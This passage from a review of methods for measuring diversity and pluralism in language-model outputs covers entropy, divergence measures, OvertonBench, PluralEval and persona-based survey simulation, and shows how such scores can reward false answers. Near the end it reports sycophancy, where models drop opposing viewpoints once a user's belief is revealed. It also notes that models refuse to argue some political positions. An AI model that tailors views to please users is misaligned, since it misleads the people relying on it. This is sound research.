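where m is the number of points with more than one valid token, ε is the share of invalid output the user will accept, and c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. If almost no errors are acceptable, then, each choice at least halves the possible diversity.

Real models can also rank invalid tokens above valid ones, so even a well-chosen cutoff can let errors in. To separate this problem from that of choosing the cutoff, the researchers gave a sampling rule the number of valid next tokens, but not which tokens they were. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, this was enough to reach full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens correctly, but ordinary sampling rules couldn't identify where the valid part of the ranking ended. For random digits, the same information was not enough to raise diversity at once.

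For most prompts nobody can list all the valid answers, but it is often obvious which of two prompts has more of them. "Name a land animal" has more than "What is the fastest land animal?" In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) wrote 9,300 such pairs and sampled ten responses per prompt from five small models. They checked how often various measures gave the higher score to the prompt with more valid answers. Guessing would be right half the time. The best measures, versions of a score for how widely the responses' embeddings scatter, were right 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning before computing entropy, was right 48% to 58% of the time.

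These results are hard to interpret because when a measure gets a pair wrong, it may have misjudged the spread, or the model may really have varied its answers more on the narrower prompt. To grade either the measures or the models, Yu and colleagues have to assume that the other is roughly right. They also acknowledge that size doesn't measure content. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong capital still has the right number of answers.

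Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, propose comparing the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution they should have. This would detect both a wrong capital and a physicist named too often. The comparison is easy when the prompt determines the target distribution. If the prompt asks for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up a tenth of the time, but GPT-4o may say 7 more than 60% of the time. For advice, politics or morals, someone has to choose the target, and Hu and colleagues note that the result's reliability depends on that choice.

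### Questions with more than one reading

The taxonomy's example of a question with one correct answer is hard to classify, because the largest Spanish-speaking country is Mexico by population and Argentina by area. A model that sometimes says "Mexico" and sometimes "Argentina" looks unreliable if an evaluator keeps the question in the first category, and ideal if she moves it to the second. Either way, a user who asks once gets one name and no hint that there was a choice. The best response gives both countries and says which measure each one depends on. If a model gave this response every time, its lack of diversity across samples would not be a flaw.

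Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives a similar example. The question "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two correct answers, Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump after that. Kirsten and colleagues give the example "Which continent is the most diverse?", where the answer depends on what kind of diversity the user means. In all these cases, an evaluator can attach a condition to each answer, so that "Argentina" is valid only with "by area". The evaluator still has to judge which readings a user might plausibly intend, because a strained enough condition can make almost any answer valid. For example, Sydney would be the capital of Australia if "capital" meant the largest city.

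Some responses also need agreement in one part and variety in another. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should be the same every time, but the range of treatments should be wide. A single diversity score combines both parts, so a model could raise its score by varying the doses it says are safe.

### Who supplies the valid set

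All of these metrics need someone to decide which answers are valid, and they handle the vaccine question well only if that person judges it correctly. In the taxonomy, "Do vaccines cause autism?" could belong to the first category, where a second answer counts against the model. It could also pass for an encyclopaedia question. Jain and colleagues describe those as questions with credible references, but the instructions for the judge mention only "different factual perspectives", so a response that blames vaccines would count as a further perspective.

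Two of the researchers sorted more than half of the 344 prompts into categories by hand. They disagreed about 11 and settled those by discussion. The source dataset determined the category of the rest. Commercial models chose the same category as the researchers for 82% to 86% of prompts, and two small open models did so for 46% and 56%.

Kirsten and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about how to determine validity and assume that someone outside the metric can judge it. But to find out how many real questions have several valid answers, they used a definition that can count wrong answers as valid. They had GPT-4o label 500 questions from chat logs and told it that a question has multiple valid answers if different people could answer it differently. About 75% of the questions qualified. The vaccine question would also qualify, because part of the public answers it wrongly.

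A reward model can also be used to judge whether answers are valid. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, add up the quality scores of all the distinct answers in a set and divide by the highest total that a set of that size could reach. Where a complete list of answers exists, such as the countries of North America, quality means being on the list. For open-ended requests, a reward model assigns the score. Repeating a correct answer in different words adds nothing under this formula, but a distinct false answer adds something whenever the reward model gives it more than zero, so the metric would reward well-written dissent on a settled question. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions with many good answers, and they removed four questions from one dataset because each had only one.

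A strict list of valid answers carries the opposite risk of excluding a correct one, because today's consensus may be wrong. Kirsten and colleagues cite the philosopher Kevin Zollman's argument that a research community that converges too quickly can settle on an inferior theory. His argument is a good reason to keep serious minority hypotheses in the valid set, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide which hypotheses are serious.

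When parties disagree about which answers are valid, a model's score depends on whose list the metric uses. Suppose a Moroccan official and a Polisario official each list the valid answers to "Which state does Western Sahara belong to?", and each list has one entry. A model that always repeats Morocco's claim gets full coverage on the Moroccan official's list and none on the Polisario official's, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either result. Some benchmarks collect viewpoints from many people instead of having one author write the list, but their designers then have to decide whose views to include.

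## Matching the opinions of a population

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between rival lists of valid answers can survey the public instead. The results give her a target for distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Sorensen and colleagues see this as crucial for models that stand in for people, such as those used to test a survey before paying for real respondents.

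### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The evaluator needs the share of people who give each answer, P(y), and the model's share, Q(y). She can get P(y) from a survey. To get Q(y), she can count sampled answers, read off the model's probability for each option, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these three methods as interchangeable.

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

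TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose residents split 50–30–20 over car-free streets and a model's answers split 70–20–10. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, and the total variation is half their sum, or 0.2. A fifth of the model's answers would have to change for the two to match.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) uses entropy. If M is the average of P and Q, then

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

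Jensen–Shannon divergence is never negative because entropy is concave. Both it and total variation are 0 when the model matches the public perfectly. When the model and the public have no answer in common, total variation is 1 and Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum divergence 1, and some report the square root of the divergence.

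Neither measure rewards variety for its own sake. Suppose 99% of the public condemns murder. A model that condemns it every time has a total variation of 0.01 from the public, while one that condemns it two times in three has 0.32. Entropy would score the second model higher. Swapping the labels on a model's answers would also ruin its match with the public but leave its entropy unchanged. The charge's third premise, that adding unsupported answers raises the score, therefore fails here, because a concentrated answer scores best where people agree.

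A model can score well and still leave out an answer entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70–20–10 over three answers and a model splits 70–30–0. The total variation between them is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

### When part of the public is wrong

Suppose 30% of a population believes that vaccines cause autism. The table shows how models that give this false answer at different rates would score when compared with that population.

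| Model's false answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.117 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.046 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.342 |

To get a perfect score, a model must give the false answer 30% of the time. A model that is always right does no better on total variation than one that is wrong 60% of the time. It does much worse on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for never giving a common answer. Manufactured disagreement can therefore also raise a score based on human data, if some people hold the mistaken view.

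Whether a model should reproduce a population's false answers depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to forecast a survey needs the model to give false answers as often as respondents do. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Using the same score to grade an assistant that parents ask about vaccines is a problem, because the score would reward the assistant for giving false answers as often as the population does.

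Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model will output common opinions more often, "even if this response is harmful". They suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. If the evaluator removed the false answer and rescaled the rest, the always-correct model would match the resulting distribution perfectly. But a window that admits any widely held view would still include the false answer.

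The model could also report opinions instead of imitating them. It could tell every user that about 30% of people believe in a link and that large studies have found none. An evaluator could then check the 30% figure against the survey without rewarding false answers about vaccines.

Models also seem to be better at estimating the spread of opinion than at answering as individual respondents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, and asked either for the answer such a person would give or for the probability of each answer. On the US General Social Survey, the probabilities had a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human shares of 0.011 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for the single answers.

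### Invented differences between groups

A model can match the opinions of a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right, so its total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

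They offer this as a mathematical possibility, but they also warn that researchers have observed models inventing differences on questions that a population's groups answer alike. A model that does this "amplifies stereotypes rather than representing diversity". Asking a model to answer as a conservative and then as a liberal prompts it to vary its answers, and it may do so whether or not real conservatives and liberals disagree.

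Chen and colleagues found that language models can exaggerate differences of opinion between groups. Across the seven political categories in the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24%. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers to that question, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differ by less than five points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the gap at 74 points.

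The researchers counted a split as spurious if real groups differed by at most 10 points and the model's groups by at least 25. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet 4.6 produced spurious splits for 28% of the combinations of question and demographic attribute, and other models did so for up to 41%. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones. The population totals still looked reasonable, especially when the models gave probabilities, so a paper that reported only the totals would have missed the spurious splits.

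Models can also make groups look more alike than they are, as Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found in *Necessary for What?*. They gave models each respondent's answers to eight other questions as well as a demographic record. The models kept group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. When the researchers shuffled the demographic records among respondents, the groups' simulated answers followed the label in the prompt more than the person whose earlier answers the model had seen. The earlier answers may explain why these models understated differences that Chen's models, which had only demographics, exaggerated.

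In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) show that the prompt strongly affects how much simulated answers differ between countries, and that an ordinary matching score picks up little of this effect. They calculated how far each country's simulated answers lie from the average of all the countries, then divided the result by the same figure for real people, so 100% means the differences are as large as they really are. Prompts that specified only the respondent's country exaggerated the differences, at 184% to 501%. Prompts with detailed personas erased much of the real difference, at 14% to 59%, yet they had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence, meaning the closest match to real answers, in six of eight comparisons.

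Real countries differ from one another by much less than a typical model differs from any of them. Chae and colleagues replaced every country's real answers with the average, which removes national differences. These averaged answers diverged from the real ones by only 9% of the models' median divergence on the values survey and 2% on a personality test. An evaluator who picks the method with the best score may therefore pick one that gives every country the same answers. The personas in this study had attributes that did not depend on the country, which is an extreme case and probably accounts for some of the flattening.

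### Open-ended text

Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a list of answers, as survey questions do. To compare open-ended text with a population's opinions, researchers have to build the categories from human writing.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, did this for reviews of 100 books on Goodreads. For each book, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by meaning. Complaints about a slow plot, for example, might form one group. They then compared how often each group appeared in other human reviews and in reviews by five models. To get more variety, they either raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 or gave the model a different persona for each review. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human reviews.

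| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.5 | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Majer and colleagues write that personas beat temperature for every model, but their figures show this for only three of the five. For the two OLMo models, the higher temperature matched the human reviews at least as well as personas did and covered more of the topics in them.

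The models also matched topics much more easily than whole opinions. When the researchers sorted entire reviews into five types by the mix of topics in each, human reviews of a book covered 4.9 types on average, while the models' reviews covered between 1.4 and 2.5, whatever the prompt. The method also leaves sentences that fit no human group out of the comparison, so a model could invent a complaint that no reader made without being penalized.

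Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tracked model responses that were unlike any human response. They represented human and model responses as embeddings and defined a small neighbourhood around each human response. In a task that asked for unusual uses for an everyday object, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the share of human responses with a model response nearby from 21% to 50%, averaged over five models. The share of model responses near any human response fell from 97% to 92%.

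Yang and colleagues consider model responses that aren't close to any in the human reference sample arguably less useful. But when they tested a second group of people in the same way, only 90% of that group's responses were close to one from the first group, so a response can differ from the reference sample without being wrong. The second group's responses also came close to 89% of the first group's, a far larger share than any model's did. The models fell furthest behind on unusual human responses, which an average over all responses would partly hide.

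### More varied than people

Most studies of homogenisation assume that models' answers vary too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested for both too little and too much variation. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and divided the model's probability by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, where the model's answers are more varied than people's.

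On three opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, which means their answers varied too little. The fourth was closest to the human level. The researchers then compared programs written by the models with programs people had submitted to coding problems, measuring structural similarity instead of exact matches. Two of the four models varied too much on this test. Training on human programs brought them closer to the human level by making their output less varied, which a plain diversity metric would have recorded as a loss. Some of the extra variety may have been error, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python.

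For surveys, about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring every model's median within 10% of the human level. Smaller amounts sometimes moved the median further from that level. One model that had started near the human level rose to 2.22 before it came back down.

This ratio doesn't assume that more variety is better, but like entropy, it doesn't measure whether answers are true. In the vaccine example, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always gives the correct answer agrees with itself 100% of the time, so its ratio is 1.72, and Skobelev and colleagues would class it as collapsed. A model that blames vaccines 70% of the time has a perfect ratio of 1. Total variation would at least show that the second model differs from the population, because it compares the share of each answer.

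### What alignment removed

Alignment, the part of post-training that makes a model's answers more helpful and acceptable to people, usually makes them less varied too. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) was an influential early attempt to find out what is lost. It compared the base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on two sets of questions that have more than one defensible answer, or at least draw differing answers. The chat model's answers were more alike and far longer, averaging 412 words against 37 on the larger set.

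Lake and colleagues drew five answers from the base model for each answer from the chat model. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. The chat answer left out mostly unhelpful material and combined the rest into one long response. Base answers tended to say yes or no, while chat answers tended to present both sides. The researchers concluded that alignment had reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism, with little useful information lost.

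The study behind that conclusion measured distributional pluralism by how much the answers overlapped in vocabulary, without comparing them to any population, so the base model's mixture of yes and no may not have matched anyone's opinions. One of the questions was also whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and an answer that presents both sides of that is no better than a plain no.

Later work supports part of the finding. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counted only differences between outputs that met a quality standard, and found that models tuned on human preferences scored higher than base models because many more of their outputs met it. In code, though, the tuned models' good outputs differed less from one another. Jain and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model on preferences and found that its functional diversity held steady or rose.

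In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) quantified the split by drawing 16 answers per prompt from a small open model, Olmo 3, at each stage of post-training. On tasks with checkable answers, they measured the average distance between all the answers, then between only the correct ones. If training had merely removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. This was nearly the case on one set of programming problems, where less than 10% of the loss remained among correct answers. That share was 38% on another set of programming problems, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% in a test of following formatting instructions. The 2024 explanation therefore accounts for most of the loss in some tasks and little in others.

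A narrower model is not always more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the most frequent of 16 answers was right less often than a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

The method also fails on prompts with no correct answers, where it would matter most for pluralism. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason step by step lost 78% of its variety. Without correct answers to filter by, Karouzos and colleagues could not separate lost errors from lost opinions. A classifier still found contradictions among the remaining answers, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these came from different points of view or from incoherence, or which perspectives had disappeared.

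## Covering the range of reasonable views

A model can match a survey perfectly across many answers and still give each user only one side. Under Overton pluralism, a single response should cover the whole range of reasonable views, regardless of how many people hold each. The evaluator then needs a list of reasonable views instead of survey percentages, and the score's accuracy depends on that list.

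### What makes an answer reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The answers that meet either condition make up the question's Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

If 30% of a population believes that vaccines cause autism, the claim probably passes the agreement test even though it fails the evidence test. Sorensen and colleagues don't say how much of the population must agree, but 30% would be significant on most readings.

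They propose Overton pluralism for questions with no single established correct answer. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The vaccine question could therefore qualify for Overton pluralism. When 30% disagree, there is no overwhelming majority, and a determined sceptic can always reply that no study conclusively verifies the absence of an effect. The agreement test would also count a misconception as correct if nearly everyone shared it.

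The agreement test is still needed for questions of value. No study can show that quiet matters more than shop access, so evidence alone can't settle which positions on car-free streets are reasonable. These positions belong on the list because residents hold them and have values that support them. Agreement becomes a problem when it replaces evidence on a question of fact, and avoiding that requires some way to tell questions of fact from questions of value.

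Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window could lead to false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if the opposing positions had comparable support. They allow for extra restrictions on the window, such as safety rules. They also suggest that a response could state how much support each answer has, although they note that models struggle to do this.

### How OvertonBench works

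*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, a benchmark in which people say whether a model's response represents their view.

They chose 60 questions on which people disagree about values. Fifteen came from a set of 30 that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used to measure political slant, and 45 came from PRISM. They dropped political questions that had produced near-consensus in a pilot study, and PRISM questions that required factual recall or specialised knowledge.

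They then recruited 1,208 people in the United States, in proportion to the population's age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, participants first wrote a short statement of their own view. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well responses from eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, represented their perspective. Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

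An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online system for mapping opinion in large groups, sorted participants who voted alike into clusters. It set the number of clusters separately for each question, averaging 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. The clusters seem to reflect real differences, since people agreed with 85% of the statements they saw from their own cluster and 49% of those from outside it. The method also avoids embeddings, which often place a claim close to its denial.

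Each cluster stands for one viewpoint. A response covers that viewpoint if the cluster's members rate the response at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The plain score for a question is the share of viewpoints the response covers, and the weighted score is the share of participants whose viewpoints it covers. A model's overall score is its average across questions.

On gun control, for example, the participants fell into six clusters. A response that represented the people who wanted stricter laws (about 61%) and those with a particular mixed position (about 5%) would cover two of the six viewpoints, giving it a plain score of 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models covered none of the viewpoints.

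### Low scores and tiny clusters

The table compares the models with two reference points. One is a hypothetical response that satisfies only the largest cluster on every question. The other pools all eight models and counts a viewpoint as covered if any of them covers it. The models' scores are adjusted for question difficulty.

| | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster only | 0.17 | 0.52 |
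| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Only DeepSeek V3 beat the largest-cluster response on the weighted score, and only narrowly. The models often failed to satisfy even the most common viewpoint.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat the gap between these scores and 1 as room for improvement, but nobody knows how much of it a model could close. A person who opposes gun control may not feel "mostly represented" by an essay that gives her opponents equal space, however fairly it states her own view. The pooled figure doesn't show how much of the gap a single response could close, because a different response can satisfy each cluster. The study included no responses written by people who were trying to cover every view, which would have shown what one response can achieve.

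The plain score also gives a lot of weight to very small clusters. A question about gay conversion therapy had 13 clusters. Three models covered two of them, which together contained 82% of the participants, and got a plain score of 0.15. The weighted scores imply that each of the other 11 clusters contained a single person. o4-mini satisfied three of those people as well and got a plain score of 0.38.

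On climate policy, o4-mini covered a viewpoint that 80% of participants held, and four other models covered one that 5% held. All five got a plain score of 0.25. The plain score can credit a view held by one participant in 60, which is hardly a significant swath of the population, so it can credit a view that fails both tests for a reasonable answer. The weighted score largely avoids this problem, but it also gives little credit for a well-supported view that few people hold.

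Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their plain scores with the earlier ratings of political slant. Models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41), and the researchers suggest there may be a trade-off between neutrality and pluralism. The evidence is weak because only seven models appeared in both studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no trade-off, or a moderate relationship in the opposite direction. Neutrality and coverage are still different things, because a vague centrist answer can seem neutral to both parties while representing hardly anyone's view.

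### The automated judge

Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict them, using only the political questions. For each participant, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro her written statement and her ratings of seven responses, and asked it to predict her rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's seven other ratings and rounding gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini added little.

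They report a much more impressive figure for whole models, a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones. But each test behind that figure replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept them for the other seven, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. When all eight models are ranked by the judge's predictions, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first.

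The researchers propose that developers use the judge as a first filter, keeping four to six candidate models to test on people. They also used it to score three newer models, and it ranked Grok 4 second and Gemini 3 Pro last out of eleven. Those rankings are uncertain, given how far the judge misplaced Claude.

### If the vaccine question were included

OvertonBench has no question about vaccines and autism, and its screening should keep one out. The screening is important because the formula itself does not exclude false views. Suppose someone added the question, and the participants split into two clusters, with 70% accepting the consensus and 30% believing that vaccines cause autism. A response that stated the consensus would satisfy one cluster and score 1/2, or 0.7 if weighted by cluster size. A response that endorsed both views could satisfy both clusters and score 2/2, or 1 if weighted.

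If only one participant in 60 believed in a link, leaving out her view would lower the weighted score by less than 0.02. The plain score for stating only the consensus would still be 1/2.

A response could also mention the mistaken belief and explain that large studies have found no link. Sorensen and colleagues suggest roughly this remedy, but it probably wouldn't help a model's score, because the rating depends on whether people feel represented, and few believers would give a 4 to a response that contradicts them. People who accept the consensus might rate a response that endorses both views below 4, and the response would then lose their cluster. That is the only check on false balance, and nothing in the method ensures that it will happen.

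The screening also let through some questions that are at least partly factual, such as "Are there aliens?" and "Does social media cause harm to young people?" Another is "What is a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true?" If a cluster formed around a baseless theory, a response that endorsed that theory would gain coverage.

### Pairing coverage with validity

OvertonBench has no direct penalty for including views that no participant holds. A response that sets out every real position on car-free streets, then adds that the city should ban only red cars, loses nothing unless the addition annoys the people rating it. Wu and Bodhwani propose to fix this by pairing coverage with validity. If R is the reference set of supported views and O is the set of views in the output, coverage is again |O ∩ R| / |R|, and

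Validity = |O ∩ R| / |O|

Sorensen and colleagues had already suggested measuring the same two quantities as recall and precision, the usual terms in information retrieval. The two shares that Yang, Wenger and So measured with embeddings are versions of these.

Suppose a question has four supported views. A response that presents those four and four invented ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. Coverage alone can't distinguish it from a response that presents only the four supported views, which has a validity of 1.

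Researchers often combine the two numbers into one, called F1:

F1 = 2|O ∩ R| / (|O| + |R|)

But the combined number doesn't show which fault a response has. The eight-view response has an F1 of 0.67, and so does a response that gives two of the supported views and nothing else. F1 can also reward guessing, because adding a view raises the expected score whenever its chance of being in the reference set is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.6 would therefore gain, on average, by adding any view with more than a 30% chance of being in the set. Reporting coverage and validity separately, or requiring a minimum validity, removes much of this incentive.

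Validity penalises views that are missing from the reference set, but it doesn't penalise a false view that the set contains. The next table compares the results for the vaccine question when an evaluator builds the set by agreement and when she builds it by evidence.

| Response | Set built by agreement (both views) | Set built by evidence (consensus only) |
|---|---|---|
| States the consensus | Coverage 0.5, validity 1 | Coverage 1, validity 1 |
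| Endorses both views | Coverage 1, validity 1 | Coverage 1, validity 0.5 |

With the agreement set, the response that endorses a falsehood gets the maximum score on both coverage and validity. Adding validity to coverage therefore solves the problem of invented views but not the problem of popular falsehoods.

Both measures also depend on counting views correctly. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an evaluator has to merge paraphrases, or a response could seem to contain more positions than it does. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models tended to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contained. It tested them on opinions from Kialo, a website that organises debates into linked arguments for and against, and rewrote each opinion in several natural styles based on Reddit discussions.

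They also misclassified concessions, in which a writer grants the other side a point before arguing against it. "Some parents believe that vaccines cause autism, but large studies have found no link" has a similar structure. If a judge counted that belief as one of the response's own views, the response would gain coverage under the agreement set or lose validity under the evidence set, even though it rejects the claim.

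### A reference set from Reddit

OvertonBench gets its viewpoints from paid participants, whereas *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) draws them from existing Reddit discussions. Its framework, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 threads on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes. It splits the comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion, and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A language model then checks which viewpoints follow from the response being evaluated.

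Unlike OvertonBench, PluralEval measures precision as well as recall, so it can penalise a view that doesn't appear in the thread. The researchers ask a model for several opinions at once, such as ten possible views of a situation. If it runs out of real views, it may start to invent some, which would lower precision.

One of the paper's main findings is that models covered fewer of the viewpoints in the thread, especially the opposing ones, when the prompt revealed what the user believed. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. The models also became worse at judging which of two opinions was more popular. In one test with GPT-4.1 on moral disputes, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2%. A coverage score detects the loss of real disagreement, but a metric without a reference set might miss it if the model replaced the lost views with variations on the user's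 own.

Because the reference set is built by agreement, a misconception about inflation becomes a viewpoint that a model should cover if enough commenters repeat it. The precision measure also counts a sound point as an invention if nobody in the thread made it. Men make up a larger share of Reddit's users than of the general population, and Mundada and colleagues told their reviewers that they would present the results as specific to the platform.

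The automated matching of responses to viewpoints is only moderately reliable. In a check of 100 pairs, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors were lenient, counting opinions as matches when they were on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the same leniency applies to all of them. That is reasonable if the models make similar kinds of mistakes. But a model that pads its answer with invented opinions close to real ones would benefit more from the leniency than a model that gives fewer, accurate ones.

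Reviewers also asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring responses as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that this is hard to test because raters would have to know all the viewpoints in a thread to notice which were missing. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking each person only about their own view.

### Positions a model will argue

The term "Overton window" is also used without a reference set. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) tests which political positions a model will argue for. It uses the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions place a person on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

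The researchers told each of 27 models to write a short essay on every proposition as each of eight extreme personas, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with its proposition, and these ratings placed each persona on the economic and social axes of the political compass. A model's window is the area its personas span, as a percentage of the whole compass. Windows ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

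This is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism, because the model takes one side at a time on request. It is useful for finding positions that a model refuses to represent. But the area measures spread, so it grows as the positions move further apart, whether or not anything supports them. One proposition on the test is that astrology accurately explains many things, and an essay in favour of astrology counts towards a persona's position just as an essay on taxation does. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi acknowledge that the area doesn't measure the quality of the arguments.

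They also write that the windows are "descriptive, not prescriptive" and don't show which ideas are appropriate to discuss. But elsewhere they call the models' limited range worrying and describe ideological diversity in model outputs as a democratic imperative. If developers took the area as a target, the top-scoring model would argue for every extreme position on the compass when asked.

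## Telling disagreement between people from noise

People sometimes misread questions, click the wrong box or answer on a whim, but surveys and viewpoint benchmarks usually treat every answer as a settled view. If half of a city's residents say yes to more car-free streets and half say no, the city may be divided, or most residents may have no opinion and answer roughly at random. The percentages are the same in both cases, but only the divided city has two positions for a model to represent.

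### Entropy within and between people

Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, each answer the question many times without remembering their earlier answers. The entropy of all their answers together is the sum of two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | W) + I(Y; W)

Here Y is the answer and W is the person who gave it. H(Y | W) is the within-person part, the average entropy of each person's answers. The mutual information, I(Y; W), is the between-person part. It measures how much knowing who is answering helps you predict the answer. For two people who answer equally often, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions.

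| Residents | Total entropy (nats) | Within each person | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always says yes, Ben always says no | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ana says yes 90% of the time, Ben 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

All three pairs split 50–50 overall, so a metric that uses only the pooled answers gives them the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask each person more than once. When asked twice, the certain residents always give the same answer, those in the middle row do so 82% of the time, and the coin-tossers do so half the time.

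A person can answer the same question differently without being careless. A resident who cares equally about quiet and shop access may lean one way on Monday and the other on Friday, and over longer periods people change their minds.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers usually split the variance instead of the entropy in the same way. The share that comes from differences between people is the question's reliability, which is also the expected correlation between two rounds of answers from the same people.

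### Resampled models and assigned personas

Fifty answers from one model to one prompt all come from the same probability distribution, so the between-person part of their entropy is zero by construction. A model that says yes half the time matches the percentages of an evenly divided city, but its answers vary only through random noise. Any entropy that a higher temperature adds is also noise.

Researchers can get variation between simulated people by giving a model personas, but they then have to check that they haven't just added noise. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models answer three US opinion surveys as respondents with assigned traits such as age and party. The personas followed the party line too closely. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6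 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real people. Raising the temperature, telling the model that people hold mixed views, and adding a life story each brought the correlations closer to the human level.

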